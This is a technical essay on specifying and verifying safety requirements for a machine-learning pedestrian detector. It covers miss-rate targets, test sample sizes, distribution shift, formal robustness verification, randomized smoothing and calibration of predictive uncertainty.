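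The calculation assumes that successive video frames are independent, and Pai acknowledges that they are not. Suppose, for illustration, that a pedestrian detector uses the same rule and that one pedestrian in a hundred wears a poncho. The detector misses these people in 90 per cent of frames and everyone else in about 9 per cent. Its average miss rate is 10 per cent, as required. But the system misses almost everyone in a poncho, or about one pedestrian in a hundred, which is 50 times the tolerable rate. Pai says engineers may assume independence when they set the requirement but not when they verify it. The per-frame figure is therefore a useful target for developers, but the system also has to pass tests on complete sequences.

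### Four requirements for the detector

In the table below, SMIRK's developers tolerate one missed pedestrian in 5,000 encounters and use the rule of 6 detections in 12 frames. At 30 frames per second, 12 frames take 0.4 seconds, during which a car at 70 km/h travels about 8 metres. All thresholds are illustrative.

| Property | Metric and threshold | Conditions | Means of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
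| Performance | The detector shall miss a pedestrian in at most 10% of frames, and in 7 or more of 12 consecutive frames in fewer than 1 in 5,000 encounters | Pedestrian in the car's path, time to collision below 4 seconds, anywhere in the ODD | Run complete held-out encounters in the simulator, count each encounter once, and repeat a sample on a test track |
| Robustness | The miss rate per frame shall stay at or below 10% in each listed condition separately | Sun at 0, 30 and 60 degrees to the camera's line of sight; up to half of the pedestrian hidden; scratched lens | Vary the conditions singly and in pairs, and report every result |
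| Predictive uncertainty | Of the objects to which the detector assigns a probability below 1% of being a pedestrian, fewer than 1% shall be pedestrians | Objects reported by the radar, in the mix expected on the road | Compare the stated probabilities with the labels, using one image per object |
| Interpretability | In at least 95% of correct detections, at least 80% of the influence on the score shall come from pixels inside the pedestrian's box | All distances and backgrounds in the ODD | Estimate each pixel's influence with an attribution method, then cover the most influential pixels and measure how far the score drops |

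The performance requirement counts only pedestrians in the car's path because missing a pedestrian elsewhere, such as one walking along the pavement, can be harmless. It doesn't cover false detections, which can cause ghost braking, so those need a matching requirement.

The uncertainty requirement matters if other software treats a probability below 1 per cent as a reason not to brake. Whether a detector meets it depends on how common pedestrians are among the test objects. Even a poor detector would pass if there were too few pedestrians, so the conditions specify the mix of test objects.

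The hazard behind the interpretability requirement is a detector that relies on something irrelevant, such as the brightness of the scene, and fails when that changes. Engineers cannot calculate the 80 per cent figure from a tolerable accident rate, so they have to defend it by judgement. Passing would not prove that the detector is right, because it could rely only on the person in the poncho and still give a low score.

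### How many tests are enough

Suppose a detector passes n independent tests without a miss. If its true miss rate were p, the probability of this result would be (1 − p)ⁿ. Engineers who want 95 per cent confidence that the miss rate is below p need enough tests to bring this probability down to 0.05:

n ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p)

For small values of p this is roughly 3 ÷ p.

| Miss rate to rule out | Independent tests needed, with no miss |
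|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 5,000 | 14,978 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3 million |

The confidence applies to the test procedure, which would pass a detector with a miss rate of p or more at most 5 per cent of the time. In the sample requirements, testing the uncertainty threshold takes 299 objects, and testing the limit on missed encounters takes 14,978 encounters. If the detector fails in one encounter, the total rises to about 23,700, which is valid only if the engineers planned for this possibility in advance.

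The formula is no use for the 10 per cent limit per frame, because the detector is bound to miss some frames. Here engineers have to estimate the miss rate closely enough. Pai uses Hoeffding's inequality, which holds whatever the distribution of the data:

n ≥ ln(2 ÷ δ) ÷ (2ε²)

In this formula, ε is the tolerable error in the estimate and δ is the maximum allowed probability of a larger error. Pai sets ε to 0.012, half the gap between 0.1 and 0.124, and δ to 0.001. With these values, the formula requires 26,393 independent samples. Pai notes that this figure is pessimistic and that methods with stronger assumptions need fewer samples.

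At 30 frames per second, 2,995 frames of video last only 100 seconds. If each pedestrian stays in view for three seconds, those frames show about 33 people. In the extreme case, the detector either finds a person in all 90 frames or misses them in all 90. The recording then amounts to 33 independent tests, and a perfect result would show only that the miss rate is below about 9 per cent, not 0.1 per cent. Real recordings lie somewhere between this case and fully independent frames. Different pedestrians may also share a background and lighting. The JAAD images come from five locations, and most of the videos come from one. Test engineers should therefore count encounters with pedestrians instead of frames, and spread those encounters over many places and days.

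Even a large independent sample may not represent conditions on the road. *Can you trust your ML metrics?* (Herd and Burton, 2024) distinguishes the failure rate measured in tests from the rate in operation. The gap between them depends on sample size, data quality and how well engineers understand the conditions of use. Its method uses subjective logic, a form of probability calculus that assigns each claim degrees of belief, disbelief and uncertainty. With r successes and s failures, the uncertainty is 2 ÷ (r + s + 2), so it shrinks as evidence accumulates. Engineers can then discount the result if related evidence is weak, for instance if the model's confidence scores are poorly calibrated. In a worked example from Fraunhofer IKS's *Machine learning metrics as indicator for AI safety*, a measured recall of 98 per cent becomes a conservative estimate of 96 per cent, and about 95 per cent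 once calibration is included.

Burton, Herd and Zacchi (2024) use the same logic in *Uncertainty-Aware Evaluation of Quantitative ML Safety Requirements* to judge how confidently evidence supports a safety requirement. Pai objects that they suggest the approach could help to set target values but do not explain how. The approach is more useful for judging a result against a threshold engineers already have. For example, a detector with a measured recall of 98 per cent should not pass a requirement of 97 per cent if the conservative estimate is 95 per cent.

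### Conditions that an average hides

Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, divide the ODD into situations, such as rain at night, and estimate a component's reliability in each. They tested a current object detector, YOLOv12, on the 10,000 validation images of BDD100K, a large dataset of driving scenes. These are some of their results for people:

| Situation | Found | Missed | Estimated recall | Uncertainty |
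|---|---|---|---|---|
| All situations pooled | 16,101 | 8,549 | 0.653 | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 0.650 | 0.0005 |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 0.581 | 0.005 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 0.250 | 0.083 |

The pooled figure looks precise because it rests on more than 24,000 people, but only 22 of them come from fog at dawn or dusk, so it is almost no guide to those conditions. The estimate for fog is very uncertain. The choice of starting assumption alone can move it between 0.22 and 0.28, but hardly affects the estimate for clear days. Herd and colleagues recommend either restricting use in such conditions or collecting more data there. When they combine the estimates for each situation, weighted by frequency, the average is still 0.653, but its uncertainty is 21 times as large as in the pooled calculation.

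CUBICS can also learn from a detector running in a car on the road before the detector controls anything. If the car's software gives an 80 per cent probability of rain, a missed pedestrian counts as 0.8 of a failure in rain and 0.2 of a failure in dry weather. Wrong weather labels make the method less reliable. When Herd and colleagues deliberately labelled results from clear days as fog, the detector appeared better in fog than it was.

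The method assumes a constant failure rate within each situation, which would hide a higher rate for a group such as people in dark clothing at night. It also counts a missed person far away the same as one directly in front of the car. Defining situations more finely would help, but their number grows quickly. For stop signs, Paterson and colleagues list three or four values for each of six features, which already makes 1,728 combinations. Showing a miss rate below 1 per cent in each would take more than half a million independent tests, even with no misses. Engineers therefore have to group conditions, and they need a reason to believe that the detector behaves similarly within each group.

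### Human vision as the threshold

Accident statistics rarely indicate how much fog or glare a detector should tolerate. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Marsso and colleagues, 2022) uses human vision to set the limit, requiring the machine to cope with any image changes that do not affect people's performance. If people recognise pedestrians equally well until fog has removed 40 per cent of the contrast (an illustrative figure), the detector's performance must also stay unchanged up to that point. Salay and Czarnecki, two of the co-authors, had earlier proposed invariants, and human vision offers a way to decide which changes these should include, and how large.

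A threshold based on human vision is measurable, and it reflects a reasonable expectation that a car should not hit somebody who is in plain view. But matching human ability does not guarantee that the risk is tolerable. People often overlook pedestrians in dark clothing at dusk, so the threshold would allow the detector to miss them too, just when a driver most needs help. Studying a picture on a screen is also a different task from noticing a person in time while driving.

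Human visual performance therefore works best as the minimum standard for robustness, alongside a limit on missed pedestrians that engineers derive from the hazard. The careful and competent driver in AMLAS can help set that limit, but only if someone measures how many pedestrians such a driver misses.

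## Robustness to changed conditions and disturbed inputs

A pedestrian detector may miss someone because it is dark, or because slight sensor noise has altered an image in which it would otherwise have detected them. Engineers use the term "robustness" in both cases. Robustness to distribution shift concerns performance over many images from changed conditions, and engineers estimate it by testing. Local robustness concerns a single image and every slightly altered version of it, and engineers can prove it for some networks. Each needs its own requirement, because a detector can be locally robust on daytime images and still miss most people at night.

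### Three types of shift

Let x be the part of an image around an object, and let y be the right answer, which is 1 for a pedestrian and 0 for anything else. The probability of meeting a particular x together with a particular y can be written in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x) = P(y) · P(x | y)

P(y | x) is the probability of the answer y given the image x. Distribution shift means that P(x, y) in use differs from P(x, y) in the training and test data. Researchers distinguish three types:

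| Type | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | P(x) | P(y \| x) | A larger share of driving takes place at night |
| Label shift | P(y) | P(x \| y) | Near a school, more of the objects ahead are pedestrians |
| Concept shift | P(y \| x) | Often P(x) | A new rule says that people on e-scooters count as pedestrians, so the same image has a new right answer |

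Covariate shift can make a car more dangerous although its detector is unchanged. Suppose, for illustration, that the detector misses 1 per cent of pedestrians by day and 10 per cent at night, and that a share w of encounters happens at night:

average miss rate = (1 − w) · 1% + w · 10%

With 5 per cent night driving, the average is 0.95 + 0.5 = 1.45 per cent. With 40 per cent, it is 0.6 + 4 = 4.6 per cent, more than three times as high. Engineers can calculate this before the car goes on sale in a country with long winter nights, but only if they know both rates and not just the average. A separate limit for each condition also remains meaningful when the mix changes, but it does not help with conditions that nobody thought to separate, such as streets lit by lamps of an unusual colour.

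Label shift changes how far other software can rely on a detection. Suppose a detector responds to 90 per cent of pedestrians and to 2 per cent of other objects. Where one object in ten is a pedestrian, 83 per cent of its detections are right. Where one in a hundred is a pedestrian, only 31 per cent are right, and most braking would be for objects that are not pedestrians. Under concept shift the old labels are wrong, so engineers have to relabel their data before they can measure performance. A move to a new city can cause all three types of shift at once.

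### How engineers test for shift

The test that takes the least work uses a program to corrupt existing images, which keep their labels and so don't need to be labelled again. Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich made this a standard method in 2019 with ImageNet-C, which applies 15 kinds of corruption, including noise, blur, fog and compression, to photographs at five levels of severity. ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier at the time, misclassified about 24 per cent of the clean photographs and about 61 per cent of the corrupted ones. The simulated fog is crude because it ignores distance, whereas real fog hides a person at 80 metres far more than one at 10.

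WILDS, a 2021 collection of ten datasets, is used to test how models handle real changes of place, time or equipment. One dataset contains images of lymph-node tissue from five hospitals. A standard network trained on images from three of the hospitals correctly classified about 93 per cent of new images from those three, but only about 70 per cent of images from a hospital not included in the training data.

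Testing a model on data from one new source supports only a narrow claim of robustness. *A Review of Machine Learning Approaches to Eye Disease Detection* distinguishes tests on later data, other places, other devices and other populations, and argues that passing one is no evidence of passing the others. Similarly, a car's detector that works in a second city with the same camera may still fail with next year's camera.

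Simulation lets engineers change one condition at a time, for example by replaying the same crossing at noon, at dusk and in fog, which they cannot do on public roads. *Tests and Audit Requirements*, a final report by Régnier, Girard-Satabin and colleagues from a French project on automated vehicles, describes a method that uses a formal model to generate all possible scenarios for a given situation, then runs them in a simulator connected to the car's perception software. But simulated images differ from camera images, which is itself a distribution shift, so engineers have to repeat a sample of the tests with a real camera.

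Test engineers also have to cover the whole operational design domain (ODD). Régnier and colleagues discuss an automated shuttle whose ODD includes narrow urban streets, light and heavy rain, day and night. Testing all 1,728 combinations of stop-sign conditions thoroughly would be impractical, but about 20 well-chosen combinations are enough to include every pair of values, such as fog with glare. These tests can miss a failure that occurs only when three conditions combine, such as a dark coat, rain and oncoming headlights.

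Theory is a poor substitute for testing. In a textbook bound, developers use n independent examples to choose one model out of N possible ones. With 95 per cent probability, the model's true error rate then exceeds its measured error rate by at most

√((ln N + ln 20) ÷ 2n)

If each of the 7.5 million weights in SMIRK's detector is a 32-bit number, N, the number of possible models, is 2 to the power of 240 million. Developers would then need more than 800 billion training images to reduce the gap between performance on the data and performance in use to one percentage point. On a held-out test set, about 15,000 images are enough, because training has already fixed the model and N is 1. Both figures assume that the images in use come from the same distribution as the data, so they don't cover images from a new city.

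In aviation, EASA's concept paper on machine learning also lists robustness and the absence of unintended behaviour among the main challenges. EASA plans to use results from MLEAP, a research project on approving ML applications, to complete the paper's anticipated means of compliance in these areas. MLEAP covers generalisation (performance on new data from the same distribution) and robustness.

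### Driving in fog, rain, snow and darkness

Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, trained five object detectors on 12,424 clear daytime images from BDD100K. They then tested the detectors without any adjustment on ACDC, a separate dataset of driving scenes in bad conditions. These are the results for people from YOLO11m, the most accurate of the five in clear weather:

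| Condition | People in the test images | Share found | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 4,242 | 55% | 0.64 |
| Snow | 778 | 47% | 0.58 |
| Fog | 238 | 45% | 0.57 |
| Rain | 1,826 | 42% | 0.49 |
| Night | 829 | 36% | 0.42 |

Average precision, the metric used in the stop-sign requirements, is calculated here for people only. The figures include everyone in the picture, even people far from the car's path, so they are not comparable with a limit such as 10 per cent for pedestrians directly ahead. The ranking of the conditions is more informative. The detector missed nearly two thirds of the people at night, compared with a little under half on a clear day.

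Mahin and colleagues attribute the losses solely to the change in environment. Their design does not fully support this, because ACDC also differs from BDD100K in its streets and cameras, and they had no clear-day ACDC results to compare against. The comparison between snow and night is more reliable because both come from ACDC.

YOLO11m's score for people was a tenth lower in fog than on clear days, but an average over all types of object would have hidden this. Over cars, buses, trucks and people together, it scored 0.688 in fog and 0.682 on clear days. It did better on buses and trucks in fog, though the fog images contain only 23 buses.

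The study also shows why a robustness requirement should set a minimum score in bad conditions. Mahin and colleagues rank detectors by the share of their clear-weather score that they keep in bad conditions. Faster R-CNN came first with 80 per cent, ahead of YOLO11m with 75 per cent. But YOLO11m had the higher average score in bad conditions, 0.51 against 0.45. A requirement to lose no more than a fifth of the clear-weather score would have accepted Faster R-CNN and rejected YOLO11m, even though YOLO11m was more accurate in bad conditions.

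Another weakness of average precision is that it summarises performance over all possible thresholds, while a car uses one. In *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026) took a fixed detector and set its threshold so that it would miss at most 20 per cent of objects on clear days. At night it missed 28 to 36 per cent. Lowering the threshold restored the 20 per cent limit but produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image, which makes the detector useless for braking.

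Errors in fog were much easier to correct than errors at night. On DAWN, a set of real traffic images in bad weather, a single threshold for all conditions missed 25 per cent of objects in fog. Separate thresholds brought the miss rate below 20 per cent in every condition, with 1.6 to 6.2 false alarms per image. The night and fog figures come from different datasets, so they do not measure exactly how much harder night is, but they suggest that shift can harm detection in two ways. Sometimes all the scores move but still separate objects from background, and a new threshold corrects much of the error. In other cases, the scores of objects and background overlap so much that no threshold works well.

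### Models in a new hospital

Medicine offers many direct tests of a change of place, because researchers can apply a finished model to images from another hospital. *NeuroPlast* reports two such tests without retraining. A chest X-ray model trained on children in Guangzhou correctly classified 97.9 per cent of images from its own source and 79.5 per cent of images from Qatar and Bangladesh. It still found 99.4 per cent of the pneumonia cases there, but wrongly reported pneumonia in about 41 per cent of healthy people.

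This resembles the fog example. The X-ray model gave a randomly chosen sick person a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy person about 95 per cent of the time (this probability is the area under the curve, or AUC). Its ranking therefore remained largely intact after the move, and a new threshold might recover much of the loss. The second model, for skin cancer, did far worse. It found 45.2 per cent of melanomas in images from Vienna, where its training data came from, but 18.6 per cent in images from Barcelona.

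Some models perform well on new data by one measure and less well by another. *A Resource-Efficient Hybrid Deep Learning Framework with External Validation* describes a model that detects bleeding in brain scans. On scans from a hospital in Iraq, the model had an AUC of 0.960 but found only 77.4 per cent of the cases of bleeding at its default threshold. A safety engineer who read only the AUC would not know how many cases the model missed.

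*Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a systematic review, found that models lost up to 24 per cent of their specificity (the share of healthy people they correctly clear) at outside sites. Sensitivity, the share of sick people they find, stayed above 85 per cent in most of these tests. These results probably overstate how robust the field's models are, because many developers never run such a test. Only 18.8 per cent of the studies in *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* used outside data, and none tested robustness to noise or shift.

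If most cancer images in a training set come from one hospital, a model may learn to recognise that hospital's stain instead of the cancer. Laboratories stain and scan tissue differently. In example images in *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026), the same type of tissue is markedly more purple from one Dutch hospital than from another. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) cites an evaluation of ten pathology foundation models, large models that developers adapt to many diagnostic tasks. For nine of them, researchers could predict which hospital an image came from with 93 to 99 per cent accuracy, based on the model's internal representation of the image.

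### Reducing the effect of shift

The most direct remedy is to collect training data from the conditions in which the model will work. For a car, this means driving at night, in fog and in a new city, and labelling the data. This is slow, and rare conditions still provide few examples. After retraining, the team also has to repeat its earlier tests.

Developers can augment their training data with altered copies of existing images, such as darker or blurred ones, or with new images produced by a generative model. The radiology review reports that generated images raised one model's AUC on outside data from 0.836 to 0.933, which is a large gain but comes from a single model. Developers must also keep the test separate from the augmentation. If they train a detector on the same artificial fog they test it on, a good result mainly shows that it has learned that fog filter.

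Large-scale pretraining exposes a model to many more images before developers adapt it to its task. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* cites a comparison of 20 pathology models in which those with more training data tended to be more robust to a change of hospital (correlation 0.692). Robustness scores ranged from 0.463 to 0.877, and no model was fully robust. The correlation does not show whether the amount of data, its variety or other differences in design explain the greater robustness.

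Targeted fine-tuning has since improved on this. The PathoROB benchmark scores whether a model places images close together because they show the same biology or come from the same hospital. It covers 28 biological classes and 34 medical centres, according to *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026). *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) describes training that counteracts differences in stain and scanner. This training raised the score of every model tested by between 0.048 and 0.366, to around 0.9. The models' ability to separate biological classes changed comparatively little, although it fell slightly for every model on one dataset.

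This approach works when developers know what kind of difference to remove. Differences in stain and scanner are obvious ones, but nobody has a complete list of the ways a new city might differ. A car may therefore still meet conditions outside its tests, and it needs a run-time monitor to detect them.

### Local robustness and how to prove it

Local robustness is a precise statement about one input. If F is the model's answer, x the original image and ε the largest permitted change, the model is locally robust at x if

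F(x′) = F(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

The double bars stand for a distance between two images. This is often the maximum norm, which is the largest change to any single colour value. Researchers call the set of permitted images an epsilon-ball. With ε = 1/255, each colour value can stay the same or move up or down by one step on the 255-step scale of an ordinary digital image, a change nobody would notice. One of SMIRK's images has about 1.08 million colour values, so the ball contains roughly 3 to the power of 1.08 million images, too many to test them all.

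Verification tools calculate with ranges instead. Consider an illustrative network with two inputs, x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.4, and two neurons, a and b:

a = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

b = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

score = a − b

The score is 1.0 − 0.2 = 0.8, and the network reports a pedestrian at 0.5 or more. With ε = 0.1, x₁ lies between 0.5 and 0.7, and x₂ between 0.3 and 0.5. So a lies between 0.8 and 1.2, and b between 0 and 0.4. The lowest score these ranges allow is 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4, which is below the threshold, so this simple calculation doesn't prove that the network will still report a pedestrian for every such input.

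The calculated minimum score was too low, because a reaches its minimum only if x₁ is 0.5 and b reaches its maximum only if x₁ is 0.7, and x₁ cannot be both at once. Linear bound propagation avoids this error by carrying formulas through the network instead of ranges. Neither expression inside the brackets can be negative, so the score is (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₂, which is at least 0.6. The network therefore reports a pedestrian for every input in the ball.

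In a real network, the sum inside many neurons can be positive or negative, so the tool has to enclose each of these neurons between straight lines, which loosens the bounds. If the bounds become too loose, the tool picks one of these neurons, splits the problem into a case where it is active and a case where it is inactive, and bounds each separately. In the worst case, 30 such neurons lead to more than a billion cases. A run ends in a proof, a counterexample (an altered image that changes the answer) or a timeout.

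### What verification tools can handle

Tool developers compare their programs every year. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report the results from July 2026. The winner, α,β-CROWN, uses linear bound propagation and case splitting on a graphics processor. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Some of its results are:

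| Task | Size of network | Permitted change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn advice to prevent aircraft collisions | 13,000 parameters, 5 inputs | Whole ranges of aircraft positions and speeds | All 186 settled |
| Photographs in 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters | Small change to every pixel | 160 of 200 settled |
| Photographs, VGG-16 network | 138 million parameters | From one pixel to all pixels | 18 of 18 proved |
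| Photographs, small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 parameters | 1/255 | 123 of 200 proved |
| Object detection, simplified YOLO | Images of 52 by 52 pixels | Bounded change to the image | 66 of 72 proved |
| Traffic signs, networks with mostly binary weights | 0.9 to 1.8 million parameters | Five radii from 1 to 15 | 36 counterexamples, no proofs, 9 unsettled |

Whether a proof is feasible depends on more than the number of parameters. The tool handled a network with 138 million parameters on 18 problems, some of which changed only one pixel. It failed on more than a third of the problems for transformers about 2,000 times smaller, whose calculations are harder to enclose between straight lines. The team behind α,β-CROWN, which proposed the transformer problems, had also removed the easy ones.

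The YOLO network is the closest in the competition to a pedestrian detector. For each image, the tool had to prove that at least one box would still identify the same object with sufficient confidence. But the network is much smaller than the original YOLOv2, and SMIRK's images have more than 130 times as many pixels as the competition's. No result in the competition shows that a proof is feasible for a full-size detector at a car camera's resolution.

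Researchers can train a network so that its robustness is easier to prove. One competition network trained this way on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) classifies 83.5 per cent of test images correctly. For 66.0 per cent of test images, a tool can also prove that the correct answer stays the same under changes of up to 2/255. A network with the same design trained for changes of up to 8/255 classifies only 57.2 per cent correctly, with proofs for 35.5 per cent. An assurance argument has to address this trade-off between provable robustness and accuracy.

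A verifier can also be wrong. Ladner and colleagues count one incorrect result for the winner and 94 for the tool in fourth place, including missing or invalid counterexamples. Another tool reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, but almost none of them have a known counterexample, so this set might not expose a faulty proof. Vibecheck, which its developers wrote in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second and had no incorrect results. For a safety case, engineers need evidence that the verifier is reliable, as well as evidence about the network. They could, for instance, have a second tool repeat the proofs.

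ISO/IEC 24029 is a standard for assessing the robustness of neural networks. Part 1 (2021) groups the methods into statistical methods, which measure performance on test data; formal methods, which prove a property; and empirical methods, which rely on trials and human judgement. Part 2 (2023) explains how to use formal methods, including how to state a property over a region of inputs and when to check it during development and use. It does not specify how large ε should be for a pedestrian detector, so engineers still have to justify that value based on the hazard.

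### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing works for networks that are too large for bound propagation, because it needs only their outputs. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter established the form in common use in 2019. The software makes many copies of an image, adds independent random noise with standard deviation σ to every colour value, runs the network on each copy and takes the most frequent answer. If the network gives this answer with a probability of at least p, the majority answer cannot change within the radius

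R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The formula is the two-class bound, which assigns the remaining probability, 1 − p, to a single rival answer. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33 and the radius is 1.16. If p is 0.5, the radius is zero. Distance is Euclidean (the square root of the sum of squared changes), with colour values between 0 and 1.

Engineers can only estimate p, by sampling. If 299 noisy copies all give the same answer, they can be 95 per cent confident that p is at least 0.99, by the same calculation as for 299 tests without a miss. At 30 frames per second, the network would have to run almost 9,000 times every second, a heavy load for a car's computer. The guarantee applies only to the majority vote, not to a single run of the network. Noise of σ = 0.5 is so strong that a distant pedestrian may disappear in it, so developers who want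 a larger radius have to accept a less accurate detector.

### Whether a certificate says anything about fog

Supporters of certificates can argue that testing leaves gaps between test images. Unlike a passed test of the radar logic, a passed test of a network is little evidence that it will handle similar inputs correctly. A proof of local robustness partly fills this gap because it covers every image near the tested one, including the worst case, which random tests rarely find. Sensor noise and mild image compression can cause changes of about the size that such proofs cover. A counterexample is also useful, because a detector that stops detecting a pedestrian when each pixel changes by one step is unreliable in any weather.

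Fog, however, lies far outside the ball. A common formula for it is

new value = t · old value + (1 − t) · brightness of the fog

where t is the share of light that gets through. Suppose, for illustration, that t is 0.6, a dark coat has a value of 0.2 and the fog 0.8. The coat's new value is 0.12 + 0.32 = 0.44, a change of 0.24 or about 61 steps out of 255. The specially trained networks in the competition have certificates for at most 8 steps. The smoothing radius of 1.16 looks larger but is not. If a change affects all 1.08 million colour values of a SMIRK image equally, the radius allows less than a third of one step for each.

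A larger ε would not solve this. If every pixel could change by 61 steps, a coat and a background up to 122 steps apart could become identical. The ball would then include images in which nobody is visible, and no detector could give the right answer for all of them. Fog changes many pixels by a large amount, but in a coordinated way, whereas a ball lets each pixel change independently.

A better approach is to describe the change itself. With the fog formula, engineers could ask for a proof for every t between 0.6 and 1, which is one range instead of a million. Some competition problems already do this. In one set, a generative model produces sheared versions of handwritten digits, and the proof has to cover a range of the generator's settings. The best tools settled all 72 of these problems. Another set covers camera movements in indoor scenes, and the best tools settled 99 out of 100,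 but the movements are only about a hundredth of a millimetre. A proof about generated images also applies to the real world only as far as those images resemble it.

Nobody can write a formula for the set of images a car's camera will capture in a new city, so engineers cannot prove anything about that set and need data from that city or similar ones. A certificate for an epsilon-ball is useful evidence about small sensor disturbances but provides almost none about fog. For fog, engineers need real foggy images, supplemented by proofs over a fog model where the network is small enough. Both kinds of proof apply to the images the engineers chose, and whether those images represent the pedestrians a car will meet is a statistical question.

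### What a robustness requirement must name

The requirement "The detector shall be robust to fog" is not testable, because two engineers could run different tests and reach opposite conclusions. The table below shows what each type of requirement has to specify, using illustrative values.

| What to name | Changed conditions | Small disturbances |
|---|---|---|
| The change and its range | Fog with a visibility of 50 to 100 metres, and of 100 to 200 metres, by day and at night | Any change of up to 2/255 in each colour value |
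| The test data | At least 3,000 separate encounters in each condition, from 20 places that supplied no training data, with the production camera | 1,000 images of different pedestrians, drawn at random from the held-out test set |
| The result that counts | Miss rate for pedestrians in the car's path, at the released threshold | The score stays at or above the released threshold |
| The limit | At most 10% of encounters missed in each condition separately, with 95% confidence, and at most one false alarm per 1,000 km | Proof for at least 95% of the images in which the detector finds the pedestrian |
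| Unclear cases | Too few encounters in a condition count as a failure | A timeout counts as a failure |

The range has to be in units measurable on the road, such as metres of visibility, so that the car's operator can tell when conditions are outside it. The test has to use the released threshold, because the choice of threshold alone can decide whether a detector passes at night. A limit on false alarms prevents developers from meeting the miss rate by lowering the threshold so far that the car brakes unnecessarily. The team has to repeat the test if it changes the camera, the threshold or the weights.

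## Estimating predictive uncertainty and testing the estimate

The detector that missed the pedestrian in the poncho gave the image a score of 0.31. A 31 per cent chance that a person was in the road would have been reason enough to slow down, but the scores of most networks are not reliable probabilities. Engineers therefore have to correct the scores or estimate uncertainty in another way, and then test the estimate as they would test any other output.

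### Why a score is not a probability

The last step of a network like SMIRK's detector turns a number z, the logit, into a score:

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The result lies between 0 and 1, but the formula does not make it match how often the network is right, and training does so only indirectly. The average loss is lowest when the score equals the true probability, but a large network is trained on the same limited set of images many times. Once it classifies nearly all of them correctly, training can reduce the loss further by pushing the scores closer to 0 or 1.

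*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) reports that the confidence of larger, more accurate networks often matched their accuracy less well. On photographs in 100 classes, the confidence of a 110-layer network differed from its accuracy by 16.5 percentage points on average, compared with 4.9 points for an old five-layer design. As a possible explanation, the paper describes a training run in which the test error fell from 29 to 27 per cent while the loss on the test data rose, but it does not claim to have proved the cause.

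A model is calibrated if a share p of its outputs with confidence p is correct. To measure how far a model is from this, engineers sort its outputs into groups of similar confidence and calculate the expected calibration error (ECE):

ECE = Σ (outputs in group ÷ all outputs) · |share correct − average confidence|

Here is an illustrative calculation for 1,000 outputs:

| Outputs | Confidence | Correct | Share correct | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
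|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.9 | 150 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.03 |
| 800 | 0.6 | 560 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.8 × 0.10 = 0.08 |

The ECE is 0.03 + 0.08 = 0.11. The model is overconfident at 0.9 and underconfident at 0.6. Its average confidence is 0.66 and its overall accuracy is 0.71, so an engineer who compared only these averages would think it slightly underconfident, even though a quarter of its most confident outputs are wrong. For high-risk uses, Guo and colleagues suggest also checking the largest gap between confidence and accuracy in any group, which is 0.15 here.

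Engineers need both the expected calibration error (ECE) and the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0). Lower is better for both. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) point out in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* that a useless model can have a perfect ECE. For example, if one object in ten is a pedestrian, a detector that assigns every object a probability of 0.1 has an ECE of zero. A second detector, which assigns 0.8 to every pedestrian and 0.05 to everything else, separates the two perfectly but has an ECE of 0.065. The Brier score is better for the second detector, at about 0.006 compared with 0.09 for the first.

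### Noisy inputs and missing knowledge

*Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) connects the growing interest in two types of uncertainty with safety requirements. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the input. If a parked van hides all but a shoe, the image does not contain enough information to tell whether a person is there, however good the detector is. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned. If a detector fails to recognise a person in a poncho in a sharp image, one trained on more varied clothing could have done so. Collecting more training images helps reduce epistemic uncertainty, while reducing aleatoric uncertainty requires a better view or another sensor.

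A common way to separate the two uses several networks, or several versions of one network, and their entropy H. For a yes-or-no question, entropy is 1 bit at a probability of 0.5 and 0 at certainty. *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble* (2026) uses this calculation:

- total uncertainty = entropy of the average probability
- aleatoric part = average of the networks' entropies
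- epistemic part = total − aleatoric part

If four networks all give a probability of 0.5, the total uncertainty is 1 bit and all of it is aleatoric. If two give 0.99 and two give 0.01, the average is still 0.5 and the total is still 1 bit, but each network's entropy is 0.08 bits. The other 0.92 bits are epistemic, because the networks disagree.

Researchers dispute whether this split is well defined. A coin toss is the usual example of randomness, yet someone who knew the coin's exact physical state could predict the result better than chance. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) concludes from this that the distinction is unambiguous only within a chosen model of the situation. Similarly, a thermal camera might make the hidden pedestrian detectable, so the uncertainty would no longer count as noise.

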